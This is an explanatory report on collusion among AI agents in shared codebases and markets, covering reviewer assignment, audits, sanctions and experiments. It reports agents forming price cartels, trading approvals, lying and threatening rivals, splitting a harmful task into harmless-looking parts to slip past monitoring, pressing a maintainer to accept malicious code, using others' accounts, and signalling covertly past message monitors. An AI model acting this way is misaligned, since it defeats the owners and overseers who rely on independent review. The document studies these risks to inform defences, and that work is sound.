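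Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, separated model size from model family more carefully. In their system, some agents proposed findings about a claim and another agent audited those findings. The result depended on which model audited and hardly at all on which models proposed. But an auditor from a different family was not correct more often, nor was it more independent of a separate judge that read the same evidence.

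A reviewer from a different model family is still better than one that runs on the author's own model. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39 between two judges trained from one base model and differing only in training seed, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. But it found no consistent benefit from changing family alone, and Kohli's nine judges from seven families counted as about two independent judges. An owner would do better to plant known errors in old pull requests and pick the reviewer that catches the most errors the author's model misses.

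### Four forms of harmful coordination

So far, C has approved bad changes by mistake. A coalition can also arrange approvals in several ways, each of which calls for a different acceptance rule.

| What the agents do | Rule that answers it | What the rule costs |
|---|---|---|
| Approve each other's weak changes | Software assigns reviewers at random | Reviewers may not know the code |
| Spread a harmful change over proposals that each look harmless | Someone reviews the combined result before release | Releases wait, and the review is long |
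| Endorse a proposal from several accounts with one controller | Each principal has one approval | The owner must establish who runs each account |
| Write graph statements that cite each other | Only sources outside the shared system count | True statements without such a source stay out |

Assigning reviewers at random counters mutual approval because a promise to approve is of little use if A and C cannot arrange to review each other's changes. How much this helps depends on how many agents are colluding and how often an author can try again.

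### Who picks the reviewers

Suppose ten agents can review changes to the billing service and a change needs two approvals. Three of the ten belong to the author's coalition and will approve its bad change. The other seven are honest and always refuse it. If the software picks two reviewers at random, 45 pairs are possible, and three of those consist of two coalition members. The bad change gets through with probability

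$$\frac{\binom{3}{2}}{\binom{10}{2}} = \frac{3}{45} \approx 7\%.$$

An agent that picks its own reviewers can choose two allies and always get its change approved. In *Studying Coordination and Collusion in Multi-Agent LLM Code Reviews*, models from the GPT, Gemini and Claude families asked fellow saboteurs for reviews in 29.2% to 38.5% of cases, compared with the 20% expected from random choice.

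Random assignment thus stops 14 attempts out of 15, and the owner doesn't need to know who is in the coalition. But an agent can resubmit a change many times in a day at little cost. If each attempt gets a new random pair, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is

$$1 - \left(\frac{14}{15}\right)^{10} \approx 50\%.$$

| How the owner assigns reviewers | One attempt | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
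| The author picks two | 100% | 100% |
| Two at random, new ones each time | 7% | 50% |
| Three at random, new ones each time, all must approve | 0.8% | 8% |
| Two at random, the same two each time | 7% | 7% |

Sending a resubmitted change to the same reviewers who rejected it removes the benefit of trying again and needs no extra reviews. Adding a third reviewer also helps, but it increases the review work for every change by half. With the same reviewers, an honest reviewer that is wrong can block a good change indefinitely, so the author needs a way to appeal to a person. The software also has to recognise resubmissions. If it counts attempts by pull request, an author can reset the count by opening a new one, so it should count attempts by the change and the principal behind it.

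The 7% figure holds only if honest reviewers never miss the flaw. If each independently misses it one time in ten, a single attempt succeeds about 12% of the time. If all seven run on one model and overlook the same flaw together one time in ten, the success rate is 16%. A shared model therefore helps the coalition even when the other reviewers are not part of it.

The need for expertise also limits how random the choice can be. Suppose only five of the ten reviewers understand the tax calculator, and all three coalition members are among them. Drawing two reviewers from those five gives the bad change a 30% chance of approval. The owner could instead draw one reviewer from the experts and one from everyone else. In this example the second reviewer would always be honest, but might not understand the change well enough to refuse it.

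### Split changes and extra identities

A careful reviewer can approve every part of a harmful change. For example, three proposals might each have an innocent purpose but together let someone issue refunds without permission. Anderson describes how the hacking group GTG-1002 used this approach in a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The group had Claude divide the work into harmless-looking tasks and give them to other Claude agents, and Anthropic's monitoring failed to detect the tasks' combined purpose.

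The problem resembles a semantic conflict, since nothing is wrong until the parts are combined. Assigning reviewers at random makes it worse, because each part tends to go to a different reviewer. The owner therefore needs another review that compares the whole service with its last release to identify any new abilities. On a busy repository, that comparison may cover hundreds of changes. Limiting it to sensitive abilities, such as moving money or changing permissions, would make it manageable but would miss harm in places the owner had not thought of.

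Adding accounts to the reviewer pool makes it more likely that a coalition's members will be the only reviewers of a change. If whoever controls the three coalition members adds three more accounts, six of the thirteen reviewers belong to the coalition. Two reviewers chosen at random will then both be coalition members in 15 of 78 cases, or 19%. Anderson also mentions tests in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 pressed the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code, and copies of the model used accounts that other agents had created.

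GitHub (2022) added a setting that lets administrators stop people from using their own automation to supply a required approval. Approvals from that automation still counted by default, so that existing projects would not break. The current rules for Copilot's coding agent are stricter. GitHub says that a person who asks Copilot for a pull request can approve it, but the approval does not count and somebody else must approve as well. In effect, the rule treats the person and the agent as one party, which leaves a developer who works alone with nobody else to ask.

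Giving each principal one approval extends the idea, but it is awkward inside a company. If the company counts as the principal of A, B and C, the three agents share one approval. If each team counts separately, sales and accounts can check each other on rounding, where they disagree, but perhaps not on a shortcut that saves both teams work. The company also has to stop teams from registering agents under new names, so a person must vouch for every reviewer account.

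### Statements that support each other

In a graph, a false statement can gain apparent support without anyone approving it dishonestly. Suppose agent A records that the largest customer accepts invoices rounded down and cites a page in the company wiki. Agent B wrote that page from a project summary, and agent C wrote the summary from the graph. The graph, the wiki page and the summary now agree, and each cites a source, but the citations lead back to A's statement and never to the customer.

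A coalition could build such a circle of citations on purpose, but honest agents can also build one by accident, because each cites what it read and none checks the sources behind it. A reviewer that opens only the cited page will find that it supports the statement. Counting sources makes the problem worse, since each new summary looks like another confirmation.

The remedy is to follow every citation until it leaves the shared system, then count the separate outside sources. In the example there are none. If A had also cited an email from the customer, there would be one, however many wiki pages repeated the claim. Software can do this quickly if every statement has a recorded source, but it can't tell whether two outside documents got their information from the same place.

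This rule also excludes some true statements. For example, the reason a team chose a certain rounding method may exist only in its members' memory. The owner could let a named person be the source of such a statement and mark it as that person's word. An outside source also isn't necessarily independent, since an agent that can publish a web page can also cite it.

Someone still has to check that the source supports the statement. In the fact-checking system that Pavlíček and colleagues built, ordinary code first confirms that each quotation appears in the cited passage. An auditor then reads the quotation without knowing whether the proposing agent thought it supported or contradicted the claim, and the finding counts only if the auditor reaches the same conclusion. A reviewer of the rounding statement could likewise read the customer's email before seeing how A interpreted it.

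With that independence, the system got fewer claims right than a single reading by a small model. Out of 300 claims, it got 153 to 164 right, depending on which models filled the roles, while the single reading got 186 right. The system reached no verdict on almost half the claims. The verdicts it based on accepted quotations were correct about 77% to 81% of the time. For a graph that other agents build on, leaving a statement out is often better than accepting a false one, but an owner who adopts this method should expect many gaps. The method also doesn't entirely prevent unsupported verdicts. With the relevant evidence removed and only unrelated passages left, the single judges and the multi-agent system still decided on 7% to 14% of the claims.

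### Agreement between raters who usually disagree

Another approach is to give more weight to approvals that are surprising. Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, lets users propose notes that add context to a post. X shows a note widely only if people who normally disagree with each other rate it as helpful. The algorithm predicts the rating that user $u$ gives to note $n$ as

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n.$$

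Here $\mu$ is the average rating and $i_u$ measures how generous the user is. The product $f_u f_n$ captures partisanship and is large and positive when the user and the note lean the same way. The remaining term, $i_n$, is the approval that neither generosity nor partisanship explains. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) uses it to measure a note's helpfulness. The algorithm estimates all these values from past ratings, so nobody has to assign users to camps.

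A simplified case shows the effect. Let 90 raters belong to one camp and 10 to another, and give the two camps equal weight.

| | Approval in the large camp | Approval in the small camp | Approval overall | With equal weight for each camp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First note | 100% | 0% | 90% | 50% |
| Second note | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The first note would win a simple vote, but the second wins under this rule. Fifty more supporters from the large camp would not help the first note. In the billing service, the rule would give little weight to C's approval of A's work if the two had always agreed before. An approval from the accounts team's agent, which usually opposes A, would count for much more.

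The rule needs many ratings, however. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that a note needs about ten ratings before X can show it as helpful. Even among human-written notes that attracted enough attention, only 10.4% ended up as helpful and 9.0% as unhelpful, while the rest never reached a consensus. A repository that collects two reviews per pull request has far too little data for this method and could not let most good changes wait. The method would better suit a large public graph with many readers for each important statement.

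Different camps can also agree on something false. If the sales and accounts agents run on the same model, they may agree because they share a mistake. And somebody who controls accounts on both sides could fake the history of disagreement that the rule relies on. The accounts would have to rate many notes first, but that slow work is easier for software than for people.

Since September 2025, anyone has been able to run an AI writer that submits notes to Community Notes, while human contributors still decide which ones appear. Miller's team, which runs Community Notes at SpaceXAI, also runs the largest such writer. In June 2026, that writer produced 52% of the notes that X showed as helpful, and its notes received 22% of all ratings. On 42% of the posts with a helpful note, every helpful note came from an AI.

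The system treats the raters' time as its scarce resource. A new AI writer must first pass automatic checks on its last 50 notes, for example that at least 95% of them contain working links. After that, its allowance depends on its record:

$$\text{hit rate} = \frac{\text{helpful} - \text{unhelpful}}{\text{helpful} + \text{unhelpful} + \text{undecided}}$$

A hit rate of 10% allows an author 50 notes a day, and 20% allows the maximum of 500. This limits repeated attempts, because each failure lowers the rate that determines how many notes the author can submit. A repository could similarly restrict how many pull requests an agent can open if reviewers often reject them. The drawback is that agents would then favour small, safe changes, as Cursor's agents did under version checks.

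The record rewards approval, which can differ from accuracy. SpaceXAI trains its writer on past ratings to produce notes that raters will find helpful, and the writer withdraws notes that seem likely to fail. This saves raters effort, but the writer also learns what they tend to miss. All these figures come from the company that runs the system, and they measure how many notes the system produces, not how well it resists coordinated raters.

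### What agents could borrow from the fight against cartels

Regulators have far more experience with collusion than software engineers do. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) sorts the methods used against cartels and corrupt officials into five groups: sanctions, rewards for informers, monitoring and audits, market design, and governance. It proposes an equivalent of each for AI agents. The paper reports no experiment of its own, but several of its ideas fit code review.

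Market design changes the setting so that collusion is hard to sustain. In a sealed auction, a bidder can break a promise to the cartel before the others find out. Reviewers could likewise submit their verdicts without seeing anyone else's, so that none can check whether another is about to keep its side of a bargain. Idowu and colleagues also suggest hiding agents' identities or changing them regularly, which prevents stable partnerships. That would make it harder to trade favours, but the results of Ansari and colleagues suggest it would barely reduce a judge's preference for its own style. Like Anderson, Idowu and colleagues also recommend using models from different providers. Limiting what agents can see of each other makes honest cooperation harder too.

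Random audits have an advantage over random assignment because each additional bad change makes an audit more likely to catch the coalition, whereas repeated attempts helped the author get one bad change past random reviewers. Suppose a person rechecks a random 5% of all merged changes and always recognises a bad one. If A and C have traded 20 bad approvals, the audit has a $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%, chance of catching at least one. However, the audit comes too late for a change that does its damage at once, and a person has to read one merged change in twenty carefully.

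Sanctions and rewards for informers are harder to apply to code review. The paper cites a simulation in which pricing programs colluded less as the penalty for charging above the market average rose. Code review has no such price to monitor, so somebody must show that an approval was improper, and not just mistaken, before imposing a penalty. Under a leniency programme, the first member of a cartel to confess escapes punishment. Similarly, an agent that reported a traded approval could keep its permissions while its partner lost them. But agents might file false reports against rivals, or take turns colluding and confessing to collect the reward. They might also have nothing to confess, if they take part in a pattern that none of them represents as collusion.

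Idowu and colleagues see a deeper problem in agents' lack of a stable identity. A fine works on a company because the company will still exist next year. But a developer can copy an agent, alter it slightly or restart it under another name with almost no effort, so banning the old version has little effect. For a shared codebase, it may be better to sanction the principal, who can't be restarted under another name, and to take away a team's right to run reviewers if its reviewers trade approvals.

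Their governance proposals need no new technology. They recommend that the people who tune agents for performance should not also set the thresholds for detecting collusion, and that overseers should rotate, as staff do at some regulators. In the billing company, the sales team would have no say in how C reviews A's work, and C would not review the same agents month after month. A drawback of rotation is that a reviewer that has read the tax calculator's code for months knows things about it that a newcomer does not.

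## How collusion starts and lasts among competing agents

Hiding verdicts and rotating reviewers are useful only if agents would otherwise collude and keep colluding. Most of the evidence on whether they do comes from simulated markets, where researchers can calculate the competitive price and compare it with what the agents charge. Researchers have no equivalent baseline for judging whether a reviewer's approval reflects collusion.

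### Explicit and tacit collusion

Suppose two sellers each buy a product at 10 euros. Customers buy 100 units a round from whoever is cheaper, at any price up to 20 euros. If both sellers charge 20, they split the customers and each make a profit of 500 euros. But either could charge 19.99 and make almost 1,000. The other would answer with 19.98, and the price would fall until it was close to 10 and neither seller made much. Economists call this Bertrand competition.

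In explicit collusion, the sellers tell each other that they will both charge 20. In tacit collusion, they send no messages, and each keeps its price at 20 because it expects that a cut would start a price war. Customers pay the same either way, but Ghaemi's *Emergent Collusion in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Markets* points out that competition law focuses on agreement and intention, and tacit collusion may involve neither.

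Agents that promise to hold a price are still tempted to undercut it, for example by charging 19.99. Even an explicit cartel has to give its members a reason to stay, usually the profit they would lose in later rounds by leaving.

### How patient the sellers must be

Let $n$ equal sellers share a total profit of $\Pi$ per round at the high price. If one of them undercuts, they all compete from then on and earn nothing. Let $\delta$, between 0 and 1, be the value a seller places on a euro in the next round compared with a euro now. A seller that keeps the price up earns

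$$\frac{\Pi}{n}\,(1+\delta+\delta^2+\dots)=\frac{\Pi}{n(1-\delta)},$$

while a seller that undercuts earns almost all of $\Pi$ once and then nothing. Keeping the price up is at least as good if

$$\frac{\Pi}{n(1-\delta)} \geq \Pi, \quad\text{that is,}\quad \delta \geq 1-\frac{1}{n}.$$

| Sellers | Share of the profit | Lowest $\delta$ if the others notice at once | Lowest $\delta$ if they notice after two rounds |
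|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 33% | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 20% | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 8 | 12.5% | 0.875 | 0.94 |

With more sellers, each has a smaller share of the profit to lose and can gain more by taking the others' shares. The values in the last column are higher because a seller that cheats unnoticed collects $\Pi$ twice, so $\delta^2$ has to reach $1-1/n$. A public list of prices therefore helps a cartel, because it exposes a price cut immediately.

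The value of $\delta$ also depends on how likely a next round is. If the sellers' dealings have a 10% chance of ending after each round, $\delta$ can't exceed 0.9. If everyone knows which round is the last, the threat fails for perfectly rational sellers. They will all undercut in the last round, so nobody has anything to lose by undercutting in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

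A high enough $\delta$ makes a lasting high price possible but not certain. Ghaemi's survey cites the folk theorem, a game theory result that players who are patient enough can sustain almost any division of profits that leaves each at least as well off as it could guarantee itself alone. Constant undercutting is also stable, because no seller gains by being the only one to raise its price. So theory alone can't predict which outcome language-model agents will reach.

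### From prices to approvals

Agents A and C can return favours in the billing service much as sellers do. Suppose that getting a change through without a real review is worth $b$ to each of them, and that approving the other's change costs $c$, for instance because the owner may later blame the reviewer. If both approve each other's work in every round, and stop for ever once one refuses, the bargain lasts when

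$$\frac{b-c}{1-\delta} \geq b, \quad\text{that is,}\quad \delta \geq \frac{c}{b}.$$

If an approval gains the author five times what the reviewer loses by giving it, trading approvals needs a $\delta$ of only 0.2, which is lower than any cartel in the table needs. The repository also records every verdict, so A would notice a refusal at once and could refuse C's next pull request in return.

Random assignment weakens this bargain. If the software draws two reviewers from the nine other agents, C gets A's next change only two times in nine. With the same costs and benefits, the required $\delta$ rises from 0.2 to about 0.53. But if C approves without reading, it saves time, so $c$ may be zero or less. C then gains immediately from approving, whether or not A returns the favour, so separating the two agents would not help.

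Unlike sellers in a market, A and C have no price to monitor and usually work for the same company. That company wants them to cooperate on most things, can read their messages and can change the rules. An agent that starts each task with no memory of the last can return a favour only if its notes or the repository's history record it.

### High prices without a conversation

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), two GPT-4 agents set prices against each other for 300 rounds. Each agent saw both prices and its own sales and profit for the last 100 rounds. The agents kept notes for themselves but could not send messages. Their prompts didn't mention collusion or reveal that the rival was a program. Because the products differed slightly, competition would have produced a price of 1.47, above the cost of 1.00. A monopolist that controlled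 both firms would have charged 1.92.

The researchers tested two prompts, in 21 runs each, that both instructed the agent to maximize long-run profit. The first repeated that the agent should avoid anything that undermined profitability, and the second included a note that pricing below the rival usually sells more. Prices ended above the competitive level with both. The first prompt led to profits close to a monopolist's, and the second led to an average price of 1.69, roughly halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices.

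To find out why, Fish and colleagues returned to early points in finished runs, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it set its price again. The price rose by about 5% of a monopolist's markup, and a sentence about undercutting lowered it by a similar amount. So what the agents wrote about price wars did influence their prices, though only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in their notes mentioned them.

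The agents also responded to each other's price changes, but only mildly. A rival's cut of one euro was followed in the next round by a cut of about 10 cents under the prompt with the reminder about profit, and about 2 cents under the other prompt. These responses are much weaker than the permanent price war in the formula. When agents with different prompts competed, the one that priced lower earned more. Shared caution may explain the high prices as much as fear of punishment does, and two cautious copies of one model can keep prices up with very little coordination.

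The same researchers found the effect again in February 2026, when they repeated the experiment with the newer GPT-5.2 and the reminder about profit. The average price was 1.79, and profits were about halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels.

Sellers can also avoid competition by dividing up the products. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) simulated a market where two firms each chose how much of several goods to make, and found that agents divided up the goods without exchanging messages. Dividing up the files in a repository, by contrast, is often useful.

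### What a private channel adds

Anthropic put three to eight agents with the same wholesale price into a pricing game and told each to maximise its own profit. The agents began to collude almost as soon as they had a private channel. In the first round, one argued that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by round 3 they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. By the formula, eight sellers need a $\delta$ of at least 0.875 to sustain collusion. An agent that maximises its total profit over a long game gives later rounds nearly the same weight as the present one, so its $\delta$ is close to 1.

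Agents without a channel also matched each other's prices, but matching alone doesn't prove collusion, because sellers with equal costs would also end up at the same price if they competed fiercely. Whether they colluded depends on how far the price was above 10, and Anthropic doesn't report price levels for these runs.

Being able to communicate does not guarantee that a cartel will make money. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) tested five sellers and five buyers over 30 rounds. Each lot of metal was worth 80 dollars to a seller and 100 to a buyer, so the competitive price was 90. In each round, the software matched the highest bids with the lowest asking prices. In some sessions the sellers could message one another, and some of these sessions also included an overseer that read the messages, a stern message from the chief executive,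 or both.

| Sellers' situation | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| No channel | 87.71 | 613 |
| Channel | 90.52 | 451 |
| Channel and overseer | 86.24 | 365 |
| Channel and executive's message | 96.26 | 378 |
| Channel, overseer and executive's message | 96.16 | 450 |

Sellers with a channel asked for more, and their asking prices grew more alike over the session. But they earned less on average than sellers without one, presumably because buyers could also refuse to trade. Profits varied so much between sessions that this difference may be chance. The choice of measure still matters, because these sellers coordinated more when judged by their asking prices but gained nothing when judged by their profits.

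The overseer lowered prices, but it had almost no effect when the executive's message was also present. In that message, the executive threatened to decommission sellers with poor margins and told them that management was scoring them on the average price of their trades. Sellers that charged 96 and sold less were therefore doing roughly what management had asked. Similarly, if the company that owns a codebase scores agent C on how many reviews it finishes, a warning about careless approvals may have little effect.

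In a smaller auction with three sellers, three buyers and eight rounds, thirteen models had an optional chat channel and no hint about its use. *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, a post on LessWrong, reports that every model formed cartels in at least some games, and that some sellers who could not message each other made private deals with buyers instead. The share of games with a high score for illegal conduct ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4. OpenAI's o3 gave all the scores, including those for its own games, and nobody appears to have checked them independently. The ranking is therefore weak evidence, but sellers propose minimum prices and take turns winning in the quoted messages, which leaves little doubt that they were colluding.

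### Written bans and public sanctions

If agents collude unprompted, their owner might simply forbid it. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) compared a written ban with enforced rules in the market-division game in *Institutional AI*. Two firms chose how much of two goods to produce, and a good's price fell as they made more of it. The researchers tested GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash against copies of themselves and against each other, with 90 runs under each set of rules.

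In one version, each agent's prompt forbade collusion and market division. In another, a program checked the published results for signs of market division and punished the firms involved under rules that every agent could see. The penalties started with a warning, rose to 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and ended with exclusion from the market for several rounds. Firms that went back to competing could regain good standing.

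| Outcome | No rules | Written ban | Public sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |

The ban had no reliable effect, and two copies of GPT-5 Mini colluded more with the ban than without it. The sanctions reduced collusion in all six pairings. Pairs of different models colluded about as much as pairs of copies, which again suggests that mixing models is a weak safeguard.

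Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also give a condition for deterrence. If collusion earns an extra $\Delta\pi$ per round, the chance of a penalty is $p$, and the penalty costs $S$, then self-interested agents have no reason to collude when

$$pS \geq \Delta\pi.$$

If collusion is worth 100 euros a round and the program catches a quarter of it, the penalty has to cost at least 400.

The drop from 50% to 5.6% probably overstates what sanctions would do elsewhere. The program punished firms for concentration and specialisation, and the researchers used the same two quantities to measure collusion, so agents may have learned to keep those numbers down without competing harder in other ways. The researchers acknowledge that agents might game fixed thresholds. The program also issued 427 fines over the 90 runs, so the rules did not deter everyone.

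Code review would need an equally visible sign of collusion. A program could compare how often two agents approve each other's work with how often they approve other agents' work. But two honest specialists who review each other because only they understand the tax calculator would look just as suspicious, so it is better to use the count to choose cases for a person to check than to impose fines.

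### Whether the instructions are to blame

Nearly all these agents had orders to maximise profit. One could object that these orders caused the collusion, and that a coding agent with ordinary instructions wouldn't collude.

Prompt wording matters a great deal. Fish and colleagues also ran an auction in which two agents bid on an item they valued equally, so competition would push the price up to that value. When the prompt mentioned that low bids mean low payments, the agents bid well below the item's value and earned an average profit of 11.5% of it. Their profit averaged 0.6% when the prompt instead mentioned that high bids win more often. Both prompts included the instruction to maximize long-run profit, so that instruction alone can't explain the difference.

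They also tried to make their pricing agents less patient by adding to the milder prompt that profit now is always preferable to profit later. By the formula, a low enough $\delta$ should break the cartel, but the average price hardly moved, from 1.689 to 1.685, and the agents' notes mentioned price wars more often. The instruction may have been too weak, because two sellers need a $\delta$ of only 0.5 to sustain collusion, and an agent can prefer early profit with a $\delta$ well above that. Even so, an owner can't assume that an instruction will have the effect economic theory predicts. Asking the model doesn't help either. ChatGPT told the researchers that it would not lead them to collude with other sellers.

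Zeng and Rudzicz offered twelve models a secret tool for use in the bluffing card game, either a private channel to one other player or private hints for the pair, and described it as unfair to the other players. Ten models accepted at least 98% of the offers. The researchers then deleted the instruction to maximise survival and points. They found no change among the eight models with published weights, seven of which kept accepting every offer, but the results differed for the other four models.

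| Model | Channel, told to maximise | Channel, not told | Hints, told to maximise | Hints, not told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 68% | 100% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The instruction therefore explains part of the behaviour in some models and none in others. But the game still had scores and a winner, which may be enough to encourage the behaviour.

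Refusals were no more dependable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B turned down every offer of an unfair tool. When the researchers described the same tools neutrally, Claude accepted the channel every time and the hints 49% of the time, while Qwen accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hints 90%. Claude also refused tools that were openly available to all players, so its original refusals may not have been about fairness. Zeng and Rudzicz count every acceptance as a failure, which seems harsh for the neutral offers, since a player might think a private channel was an ordinary part of the game. But real tools are seldom labelled unfair, so a model that refuses only labelled ones offers little protection.

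Training may matter more than the prompt. Anderson describes Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which models run competing vending businesses. Claude agents in it often lied, formed cartels, threatened rivals and refused refunds. Anthropic attributed this to training on business tasks and to training that prepared the model for hostile agents. According to Anderson, the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out for Opus 4.8. His account gives no rates and covers only one simulation, and a model without the training may be easier for others to exploit. If his account is right, a developer can change how readily an agent joins a cartel without making the agent less capable overall.

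### Finding a willing partner

In most of these experiments the agents knew who their possible partners were. In a company's shared channel, an agent that proposes a dishonest bargain may be writing to a colleague who will report it. Suppose the chance that a colleague is willing is $q$, a successful bargain gains $G$, and a report costs $L$. An open offer pays only if

$$qG > (1-q)L.$$

In the earlier example, three of ten reviewers belong to a coalition. If they don't know one another, each has two possible allies among nine colleagues, so $q$ is 22% and the gain must be more than 3.5 times the loss. Rewards for reporting a proposed bargain raise the loss, $L$. Copies of one model may be able to predict each other's behavior, which would raise $q$.

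Zeng and Rudzicz's experiment shows that an agent's choice of partner can prevent an alliance. GPT-4.1 always accepted the private hints but chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner 97% of the time. Claude refused every invitation, so only 3% of GPT-4.1's acceptances led to a working alliance.

*Who Else Is In?* (Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can find partners while others watch. The researchers put three, five or seven agents in a simulated company channel to discuss a payments project. Two agents shared a hidden aim and had 15 rounds to identify each other, without knowing how many others had the same aim. They succeeded if each privately named the other. The researchers ran 30 trials for each combination of model and group size.

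| Model | Instructions | 3 agents | 5 agents | 7 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Aim only | 70% | 43% | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Aim only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | Aim only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Aim and general advice on signalling | 93% | 57% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Aim and general advice on signalling | 90% | 83% | 60% |
| GPT-5.1 | Aim and general advice on signalling | 43% | 13% | 3% |
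| Guessing at random | – | 25% | 6% | 3% |

Claude's private notes suggest that without advice it often held back to avoid detection, while GPT-5.1 mostly waited for the other agent to reveal itself. Claude's result rose from 0% without advice to 90% with it, so an evaluation without advice can miss an ability that the right prompt brings out.

The successful pairs recognised each other through remarks that passed as ordinary work, and no colleague reported them. Such a hint can be enough for an agent that is looking for it but too weak for a monitor to act on. When researchers set monitors that read the messages to flag no more than 5% of innocent agents, the monitors caught only 17% to 45% of the pairs that had succeeded without advice, depending on the monitor.

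All of these schemers were instructed to find a partner, so the percentages measure ability, not how often an agent would try. Once an agent found a partner, the two would still have to agree on something and keep to it. The weak monitoring results give owners a reason to check what happens to the code as well as what agents write to each other.

### Must advanced systems collude?

Some plans for controlling very capable AI rely on one system checking another. In *Applying superintelligence without collusion*, a 2022 essay, the engineer Eric Drexler disputes the assumption that such systems would inevitably collude against their users. He argues that collusion depends on conditions that people can influence. It is harder when there are many systems with different training, knowledge and goals, when some have the job of finding faults in others' work, and when they share little memory and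 have few chances to communicate or return favours.

These remedies weaken the same conditions that make a cartel last. They also make use of the fact that any one member can expose a conspiracy. If ten critics each have a 90% chance of keeping quiet about a flawed plan, and they decide independently, the chance that all ten stay silent is only 35%. If the ten are copies that always decide alike, the chance is 90%.

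Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, takes the opposite view in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, also from 2022. He expects that sufficiently intelligent systems could coordinate by reasoning about one another's code, even if their goals differ. The natural outcome would be a bargain among the systems that excludes humans, who can't reliably reason about such code. Humans could then no longer play one system off against another.

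A simple case shows why this would defeat many of Drexler's remedies. Two programs that can read each other's code play the prisoner's dilemma once. Each cooperates if the other's code is identical to its own, and betrays otherwise. They cooperate, and neither programmer can gain by changing the rule, because the code would no longer match and the other program would betray. The programs don't need future rounds, reputation or messages. Systems with different code would need a subtler rule, but the same principle applies.

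Much therefore depends on whether AI systems will be able to verify how another system will behave. Today's agents can't do this reliably. A language model consists of billions of numbers that neither people nor other models can read like a program, and an agent normally can't access another's numbers. Knowing that another agent is a copy gives some information about how it will behave, but the copies in Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma all betrayed one another.

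For present agents, the experiments favour Drexler's claim that collusion depends on conditions. Collusion varied with the wording of the prompt, pressure from an executive, the threat of a fine and, on Anderson's account, training. But two of the conditions Drexler relies on to prevent collusion helped less than one might hope. Agents kept prices high without a communication channel, and pairs of different models divided markets about as readily as pairs of copies did.

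These results don't refute Yudkowsky's claim, which is about systems far more capable than any tested here. Some of the truces among Mythos 5 agents already resemble what he describes in a small way, since they left two of the three users with nothing. An owner who relies on agents to check each other should therefore repeat the tests whenever the model changes, because the conditions that kept one generation from colluding may not hold for the next.

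## Measuring collusion in tasks the agents are meant to share

Unlike sellers in a market, agents A, B and C share a task, so the billing company may want them to agree on who does what. Nakamura and colleagues designed Colosseum to audit teams of this kind. They set a task in which they can score every outcome, let the agents talk and choose, and measure how much the team lost and which agents bore the loss.

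### One score for the whole team

Each task is a distributed constraint optimisation problem. Each agent alone sets certain variables, such as which meeting slot it will attend or which ticket it will work on. A formula turns all the agents' choices into a single score, which they should all try to maximise. Some combinations lose points, such as two agents taking the same ticket. Each agent knows only part of what affects the score, so the agents have to exchange messages before they choose.

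Let $F(x)$ be the team's score when the agents' choices are $x$. Write $x^*$ for the choices under normal operation, and $x'$ for the choices when a coalition of at least two agents has changed its own and the others have kept to theirs. The coalition is collusive if the team loses at least a fixed amount $\Delta$:

$$F(x^*) - F(x') \geq \Delta.$$

If the team normally scores 50 and the coalition brings it down to 44, the loss is 6. That counts as collusion if the auditor has set $\Delta$ at 5, but not at 10. In theory, $x^*$ is the best possible set of choices, but real teams seldom find it, so Nakamura and colleagues instead use the result the team reaches without collusion.

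A coalition can also do harm that doesn't affect the task, such as leaking entries from a colleague's calendar. The auditor can subtract a penalty from the score $F$ for each leak, but this works only for harms the auditor has thought of.

To see who gained, Nakamura's team calculates each agent's regret. This is the most the agent could have earned by changing only its own choice, minus what it did earn. Coalition advantage compares the two groups:

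$$\text{coalition advantage} = \text{mean regret of the others} - \text{mean regret of the coalition}.$$

Suppose A and C form a coalition. Their regrets are 0 and 1, and the other two agents' regrets are 2 and 3. The coalition's mean regret is 0.5 and the others' is 2.5, so the coalition's advantage is 2.

The same number can arise without coordination. Four agents with regrets of 0, 1, 2 and 3 form six possible pairs. One pair has an advantage of 2, one has an advantage of 1, two have none and two are at a disadvantage. A researcher who picked a pair at random would find a positive advantage a third of the time, even if none of the agents had colluded.

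The definition and the advantage can also give different results. If somebody has to take an unpleasant ticket, and A and C make sure it is B, the coalition gains but the team's score may not change. If it doesn't, A and C have not colluded under the definition. An owner who cares about such cases would have to include fairness in $F$.

### Tickets, hospitals and meetings

Colosseum has three environments. In each, the agents discuss the task and then make their choices through tool calls. All the agents in a run use the same model.

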